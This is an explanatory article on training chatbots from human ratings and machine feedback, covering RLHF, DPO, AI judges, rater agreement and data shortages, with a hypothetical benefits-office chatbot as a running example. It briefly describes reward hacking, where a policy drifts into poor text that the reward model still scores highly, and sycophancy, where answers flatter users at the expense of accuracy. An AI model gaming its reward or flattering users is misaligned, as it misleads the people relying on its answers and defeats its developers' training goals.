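# Human ratings and machine feedback for training chatbots when labelled data is scarce

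## What are human ratings and machine feedback, and when is a deployment short of data?

A chatbot is a language model trained to answer people. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. This gives it broad knowledge of language and facts but does not teach it to answer people. Developers teach it that afterwards, and for much of this later training they need a person or a machine to judge which answers are good.

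Human ratings are judgements of a chatbot's answers by paid raters, subject experts or users. Machine feedback is a judgement of the same answers by another model, called the judge. It can be a choice between two answers, a score or a written critique. The difference matters most to a low-data deployment, which is a chatbot service with few or no human ratings for its own task, users or language.

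### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Lambert (2026) gives an example of what pretraining leaves undone in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

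*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard outline of the later training. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user sends), and the model trains on them much as it trained on web text, by predicting the next token. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

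Good answers are slow to write, though, and there is no single correct answer for qualities such as tone or tact. Comparing answers is easier. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give this as the reason for the next stage in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, as does Lambert in the textbook chapter *Preference Data*. In that stage, the model produces two answers to one prompt, and a person picks the better one. The two answers, labelled with that choice, make a preference pair.

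Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. This kind of label records only which answer the person preferred. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong and the pair can still be useful for training.

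OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which was faster than comparing one pair at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the 33,000 prompts of this stage yielded far more than 33,000 comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, however, so they are less informative than the same number of separate comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted. They fixed this by processing each ranking as a unit.

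Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the fine-tuned chatbot with a new final layer that outputs a single score for any prompt and answer. The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot, now called the policy, answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts in this step and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead of human raters. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

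Since 2022, developers have moved to many rounds of training and added a different kind of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, so developers still rely on the preference stages for those requests.

### How choices become scores

Raters supply choices, and the reward model has to output scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

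$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to that prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.2. The formula gives $e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2}+e^{0.2}) \approx 3.32/(3.32+1.22) \approx 0.73$, so it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and it cannot show whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another.

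Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, it reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the rater preferred the answer that scored 1.2, the loss is 0.31. If they preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.31 and training makes a larger correction.

The formula assumes that everyone's choices reflect one shared set of scores, which is not quite true. Liu and colleagues note that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that a reward model that ignores these differences can be biased.

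### The penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning could simply push the scores as high as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from a collection $\rho$ and the policy's answers to them. The reference, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the model taken after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's answers,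 and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily drift from the reference is penalized.

If $\beta$ is 0.1 and an answer that scores 1.2 is now 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, its net reward is 1.2 − 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.9.

The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Direct Preference Optimization* and add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into odd or poor text that the reward model still scores highly. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. A reward model trained on few pairs presumably covers a narrower range of answers,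 so a small team has more reason to worry about reward hacking than OpenAI did.

### Direct preference optimization

Running all this is awkward. The team has to train several models and keep sampling from one of them throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

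In words, the best policy $\pi^*$ takes the reference's probabilities and scales up the answers with high reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is far too expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible answer. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss with no reward model in it. Its place goes to a quantity that the policy itself supplies, $s_\theta(x,y)$, which is short for $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ and measures how far training has raised the probability of an answer above the reference's:

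$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and the other symbols are defined as before. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so $s_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the loss for each pair is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss for a pair falls to 0.63 if training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one.

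DPO is much simpler to run, and Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with it, using labels from a model. It still depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, and it trains on a fixed set of pairs whose answers may come from other models. Researchers have not settled whether using other models' answers hurts training. The Tülu 3 team found that some of the pairs should be on-policy, with answers from the current policy or a closely related model. Two later projects, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took the preferred answers from one outside model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one, on the theory that the gap in quality between the answers matters more than their source.

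### Where the two procedures differ

None of the formulas above depends on who or what chose $y_w$, so reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can replace the human rater in RLHF with a model. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the source of the feedback as the key distinction between the two methods.

| Step | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the same | the same |
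| Models write two answers to a prompt | the same | the same |
| Someone or something labels the better answer | a person | a judge |
| The pairs train a reward model | the same | the same |
| Reinforcement learning with the drift penalty | the same | the same |

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and machine feedback at Google. Using existing preference datasets, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then used each in the same reinforcement learning procedure. A label from a judge is called a synthetic preference, and in this experiment it was a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, whereas the human label was a plain choice. Lee and colleagues also tried a shorter method in which the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, replacing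 both the human rater and the reward model.

Machine feedback means that a model, rather than a person, judges the answers. Models write the answers under both procedures. RLAIF still needs people to write the instructions that tell the judge what a good answer is.

### Four ways to be short of data

"We have no data" can describe quite different situations, and what fixes one may do nothing for another.

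A service that has not launched has no questions or reactions from users. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT. Customers seldom sent instructions to the older GPT-3 models, so raters wrote prompts for the very first InstructGPT models, basing some on uses that applicants had described on a waiting list. Launching ends this shortage. Until then, developers can use invented prompts, but real users may ask for different things.

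A chatbot with too few users remains short of data long after launch. A clinic's chatbot with 300 conversations a month would need more than nine years to collect as many prompts as OpenAI used for its reward model, and somebody would still have to rate the answers. Unusual questions, where a mistake may matter most, might come up once a year. Pooling ratings with similar services could help.

Sometimes the data exist, but outsiders aren't allowed to see them. Ouyang and colleagues filtered personal information out of their training prompts and used no data from customers who had built OpenAI's models into their own products. A general-purpose chatbot can still be trained under those restrictions. But when an answer depends on someone's income, illness or immigration status, removing personal details may remove the information needed to answer the question. Confidentiality also limits machine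 feedback. The organisation needs either permission to send queries to a judge model on another company's servers or a judge model that runs on its own computers.

A deployment can also be short of data because it serves a language or specialist field in which few people can tell a good answer from a bad one. More traffic does not add qualified raters, and more money may not either if the few who qualify already have full-time jobs. Over 96% of OpenAI's training prompts for InstructGPT were in English, so even a large collection of ratings can contain almost nothing in one of these languages. A judge may not help much, because it is a language model trained on little text in the same languages.

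A team can lack prompts as well as labels. A judge can label as many pairs as the team can pay for, but every pair needs a prompt, and so does every round of reinforcement learning. Prompts from elsewhere are a weak substitute. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared the resulting models with one fine-tuned on their own 13,000 prompts. On real customers' prompts, raters preferred the FLAN version only 30% of the time and the T0 version 27%. The public collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

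### A benefits assistant

A hypothetical public-benefits office has a chatbot that gives 20,000 answers a month, some in English and some in a language with little online text. People ask whether a part-time job will reduce their housing support, or which papers an appeal needs, and they mention their earnings, health and children. The queries are confidential. Nobody has rated any of the answers, and the office has $20,000 to spend on feedback.

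This office has plenty of users and collects 240,000 prompts a year, but it lacks labels and cannot freely send queries out for labelling. Its budget comes to one dollar for each answer in a single month. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a commercial supplier of human preference data at about half a million dollars, 25 times the office's budget, and reports that many new teams skip human data and use machine feedback or a ready-made reward model.

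The office can at least ask its own caseworkers to check the English answers. A speaker of the other language who does not know the rules will not notice when a fluent reply gets the income limit wrong, and the office may employ only two or three people who know both the language and the rules.

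## How are human ratings collected, and how reliable are they?

Companies publish little about how they collect human ratings. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how the data was collected. The appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an unusually full account of one OpenAI project, which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts.

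### A collection project from start to finish

OpenAI's researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters to do the same and discussed the cases where they disagreed. They then wrote instructions for a larger group, which listed six qualities of a good summary in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers said they had no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and told raters they would learn this through practice.

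The raters came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies. They were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Such screening presumably also favours people who share the researchers' tastes, but skipping it is risky. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 165 crowdworkers classifying texts agreed with human coders less than the coders agreed with each other.

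OpenAI built its own website for rating summaries. Raters first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean before seeing the original post, because this exposed ambiguities they might otherwise miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. In Anthropic's early chat interface, raters held a conversation with the model and chose between two replies on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. Developers usually reduce such ratings to a choice of one option over the other before they train the reward model.

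Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool. OpenAI used these to measure agreement and to show raters where they differed from others. It also checked whether raters' standards drifted over time by repeatedly asking them to compare one fixed model's summaries with human-written ones. The human-written summaries won at a roughly constant rate, so this check showed no clear sign of drift.

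A team that buys ratings from a supplier gets them in weekly batches. In the six-week contract that Lambert describes, the first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. By week four or five, the new data should visibly improve the model. A team without working training and evaluation software can't check whether it does, so it can't tell the supplier what to fix. Lambert thinks much of the data that companies buy never reaches a final model.

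### Why labels go stale

As the policy trains, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. Suppose the benefits chatbot often fails to ask how many people live in a household. Raters mark those answers down, and after a round of training the chatbot always asks, but now states income limits with too much confidence. The old labels are still correct, but hardly any of the old pairs contain the new fault, so the reward model has little basis for penalising it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this shift in answers among the main practical problems with preference data.

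On-policy pairs show raters the current model's faults and match its writing style, which varies between models. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, presumably for these reasons, though Lambert concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

Timing the purchase of ratings is awkward for a small team because suppliers schedule raters weeks ahead. If training goes badly, the team may have to keep paying for labels on a model it no longer trusts. A single purchase also covers only one version of the model.

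### How often people agree

The agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which two labellers choose the same answer. Two people flipping coins would reach 50%. OpenAI's summarisation project measured it in several ways:

| Who compared | Which summaries | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | all training data (estimate) | 73% |
| Two raters | all training data | 72% |
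| Rater and researcher | two from the same baseline model | 77% |
| Two researchers | two from the same baseline model | 73% |
| Two researchers | two from the same policy after reinforcement learning | about 65% |
| Two researchers | one from a baseline model, one by a person | about 80% |
| Two researchers, after discussion | cases they discussed | about 95% |

Raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, so better raters alone would not have eliminated the disagreement. Agreement was lowest when both answers came from the same trained policy, which is a problem because on-policy pairs are of this kind.

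Taking the majority vote of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each rater independently had a 72% chance of matching the researchers on every pair, the majority would match 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28). The shortfall suggests that some pairs are hard for everyone, and extra votes help less on those.

Keeping only the pairs that are easy to judge would raise a team's agreement rate, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that those comparisons teach the model only superficial differences. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is consistent with this. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data before training reward models. Reversing the labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the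 most clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. OpenAI also found that dropping uncertain labels generally made its reward model worse.

For chat, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters after screening. Recent figures are lower. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, three raters chose between chatbot answers. Agreement averaged 57.6% across the three pairs of raters, and one pair agreed only 49% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four labels and all agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% expected by chance. This means an average pair agreed on about 57% of items, compared with 25% by chance. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters gave the same label on only about a quarter of items.

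These results suggest that a team collecting judgements of tone or social skill shouldn't expect 73%, but the tasks differ too much to show that raters have got worse since 2020.

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health prompts. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from the answers and near 0 when it comes from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one stressed safety, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context, so an average of their scores might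 not reflect any of their clinical views.

How much raters agree depends on the question they are asked as well as the field. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 emotional-support answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement.

### Careless mistakes and real disagreement

Raters can disagree because of noise, which is random labelling error, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button. Noise averages out over many labels. But attentive raters can also disagree because they want different things, and then more labels only show which preference is more common.

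In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the causes of disagreement between raters. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers, and excluded ties and cases where everyone had only a slight preference. Raters still disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one for each. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the answers, which raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively.

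One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53. Raters disagreed about which was better, and it's hard to call either preference a mistake. Another prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server, while the other displayed its command prompt. Here clearer prompts would help more than more careful raters. Standard reward models handled such cases badly, predicting about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where people agreed.

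Sometimes a rater has no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, which reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend showing raters some items again in a later session. This would catch raters who answer at random, but not a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the others read it as "kind".

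A rater's fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence that the label is right. Wu had 50 people on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, compare chatbot answers and then justify their choices. In 200 cases, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the swap 91% of the time, though this doesn't mean their first choices were random.

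### When scores and comparisons conflict

A rater can score each answer separately (rating) or compare two answers directly (ranking). Scores show how good each answer is as well as which is better, but they are harder to check. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) dropped its 1–10 scale because it was hard to tell how well labellers were doing.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scoring answers gives the same result as comparing them in pairs. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, wrote five answers to each instruction. People scored answers from 1 to 7 and, independently, chose the better of two or called them equal. The researchers ranked the answers by score and compared that ranking with the direct choices. Across 500 comparisons, the two methods conflicted 59.4% of the time. When GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the feedback instead,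 they conflicted at almost the same rate across 42,000 comparisons.

The disagreement is milder than that figure suggests, because in 45% of the human comparisons one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14%, or about a third of the comparisons where both picked a winner. Some of this is presumably ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth rater matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit for some ties.

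Whether people scored answers or compared them also affected which chatbot seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared answers, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored answers, the gains were about 4 points from training on comparisons and about 5 from training on scores. A team that trains and tests with the same method may therefore overestimate its progress.

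### Finding mislabelled pairs

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, looked for bad labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. They applied it to a reward model and a small set of trusted pairs:

$$I(d_i) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(D_{\mathrm{val}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(d_i)$$

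Here $\ell(d_i)$ is the reward model's loss on training pair $d_i$, and $L(D_{\mathrm{val}})$ is its total loss on the trusted pairs. The gradients $\nabla_\theta$ measure how each loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters $\theta$, and the matrix $H$ accounts for the curvature of the training loss. If $I(d_i)$ is positive, giving that pair more weight would increase the model's loss on the trusted pairs, so the pair's label is worth rechecking.

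The researchers planted errors by reversing some labels to favour long or flattering answers, and the method found these errors better than GPT-4o did. They then applied the method to the original labels, using trusted pairs whose preferred answers were both helpful and short. People rechecked the 100 most suspicious pairs and judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. Among 100 random pairs, 13 were mislabelled.

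The random sample is the better guide to the whole dataset, but it has only 100 pairs, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. The rechecking also relied on human judgement. In the tests with planted errors, as few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, which a small team could manage. But the trusted pairs have to resemble the training data, and accuracy fell when they came from another dataset.

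### What raters tend to favour

Bias is error in a constant direction, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. Raters may prefer longer answers because they look more thorough, or answers with headings and lists because they look organised. They can also prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this confidence bias and recommends expert labels and fact-checking. Raters can also reward sycophancy, which is flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

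Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect than sycophancy, which written instructions rarely mention. When chat data is collected, the person who wrote the prompt often also chooses the preferred answer. Lambert asks whether someone else should choose it, to avoid rewarding flattery.

Length bias doesn't always appear. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped answers at 128 tokens, which limited how much the lengths could differ. Noisy labels can make length bias worse. As Wu reversed more labels at random, the correlation between the reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

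### Raters who use chatbots

If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and copies its choice, the "human" label is really a synthetic preference. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of behaviour by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 study submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers produced 64% of those submissions.

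The study missed help from chatbots other than ChatGPT, but choosing weekly users probably raised its estimate. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't cover. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, and they paid in all 60 payment decisions where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

Suspected chatbot use among survey respondents varies widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Based on pasted text and other clues, they suspected that under 10% of people on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk used chatbots, but they could not confirm individual cases. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a separate search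 for fully automated respondents, which found little sign of them on most platforms but flagged 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk. Many of those probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Neither study covers the professional raters that data suppliers employ, so their chatbot use could be higher or lower.

Because assistance is so concentrated, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across many tasks as well as checking single answers. A team can also bias its own labels by showing raters a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Models then scored much better against those labels than against labels from unaided people. A caseworker checking a judge's verdicts should therefore choose an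 answer before seeing the judge's.

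## How does a model produce feedback when there are no labels?

A general-purpose language model can start judging answers without any labelled examples. People still have to tell it what a good answer is, through instructions, principles or lists of criteria. The methods differ mainly in how much of this guidance they need.

### Comparing two answers

Lee and colleagues built each judging prompt from up to four parts, in order: instructions, a few worked examples (in some versions), the conversation with the two answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=", which made "1" or "2" the natural next token.

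The judge is a language model, which gives every possible next token a probability, so it doesn't have to write out its choice. The researchers read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.63 and "2" has 0.27, the first answer gets 0.70 and the second 0.30. In the version with a reasoning step, the judge first explained which answer was better, and the researchers added this explanation to the prompt before reading the two probabilities.

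Judges also tend to favour one position over the other. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two answers, their smallest judge picked the same position both times for 56% of pairs, and the largest did so for 18%. They therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A 0.70 when A comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, the final label is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. If a judge gave 0.90 to whichever answer came first, both answers would average 0.50 and the label would show no preference.

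A label such as 0.60 is called a soft label. With a plain choice, widening the gap between the reward model's two scores always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. With a soft label of 0.60, the loss is lowest when the formula predicts 60%, which happens at a gap of log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If the gap is wider than that, training narrows it.

Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, used voting instead of averaging. Their judge compared each pair several times, showing each answer first half the time, and they discarded the pair if the winner led by fewer than two votes. The judge also wrote its own answer to the prompt, then used it as a reference when criticising the two candidates. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as judge, reward models trained on these labels matched people's choices 78.2%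 of the time, compared with 74.5% for those trained on labels made with Lee and colleagues' method.

Bao and colleagues gave the judge only one principle, which was to pick the choice that "does the best for humanity". That is very little human input, and it wouldn't be enough for the benefits office, because a judge that doesn't know the income limit could write a wrong reference answer and then mark down the correct candidate.

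### How closely judges agree with people

Lee and colleagues ran their labelling experiments in 2023 with PaLM 2, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. They tested each prompt on 3,000–4,000 pairs per task. In the "short" instructions, they only asked which answer was better, while the "detailed" ones resembled the guidance for human raters.

| Judging prompt | Summaries | Helpful chat | Harmless chat |
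|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

No prompt was best for every task, and the best ones beat the short instructions by only one to three points. Examples helped with harmlessness but not with the other tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge could already do those tasks well enough without examples, and that adding them interfered.

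The size of the judge mattered much more. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model's choices matched people's 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the next largest and 62.7% for the smallest. The top figure is slightly higher than the 73–77% agreement between people in the same data, but the comparison favours the judge because Lee and colleagues had kept only the summary pairs where the human rater was highly confident.

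They also sampled 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting labels. This lowered agreement from 78.0% to 76.2% with the least random sampling and to 72.8% with the most random. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had found a small gain from averaging five explanations, but it used different models and a different test. Whether repeated sampling helps probably depends on the judge and the task.

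Judges have improved since then, but unevenly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models released between April 2024 and March 2026. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, from 2024, agreed with experts' comparisons of chatbot answers 83.2% of the time, excluding pairs the experts called ties. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed 85.1% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%.

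Newer models are much better at spotting errors but hardly better at predicting which answer people will prefer, presumably because people prefer different answers and no single prediction can match them all.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on comparisons of research ideas, presenting each pair in both orders and combining the verdicts. With ties counted as verdicts, the models matched people on 63.7% and 65.0% of comparisons, while people matched each other on about 44%. Opposite choices occurred in 10% or less of comparisons, both between models and people and between people. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of dementia-care conversations, a judge matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that such figures can overstate a judge's quality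 when the raters were split.

Some organisations have to run their own judge. *S2J* (2025) compares several models of about 7 billion parameters that were trained specifically for judging. They scored 80–88% on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs, while an ordinary chatbot of the same size scored 79%. Lambert thinks most teams don't need to train their own judge because the leading models already judge well, but he makes an exception for tasks that depend on a lot of private information.

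### Scoring answers during training

Lee and colleagues' direct scoring method avoids stale labels, because the judge scores the policy's current answers. The prompt describes a score of 1 as awful and 10 as perfect. Instead of taking the most likely score, the researchers computed a weighted average:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Here $P(i \mid y,x)$ is the probability that the judge gives to score $i$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, after rescaling so that the ten probabilities add up to 1.

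If the probabilities are 0.2 for a score of 6, 0.5 for 7 and 0.3 for 8, the weighted score is 7.1. Another answer with 0.3 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.2 on 8 gets 6.9. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so using only that score would give a tie. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1, which turns 7.1 into about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that averaging was more accurate than taking the most likely score or choice in 92 of 120 cases, across four judges and several ways of judging. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored answers one at a time, its most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, the average was right 69% of the time.

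Asking for reasoning before a score often made the score less accurate. On RewardBench, the average score from Llama 3.1 8B was 79.3% accurate without reasoning and 72.7% with it. After the judge argues for one score, most of the probability moves to that score and the finer distinctions disappear. When the same model chose between two answers, reasoning raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that reasoning helped on summaries, since their judge also chose between two answers.

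People supply only the scoring instructions and the prompts, but the judge has to score every answer produced in training. The team can use the weighted average only if it can see the judge's probabilities.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and used them in two stages.

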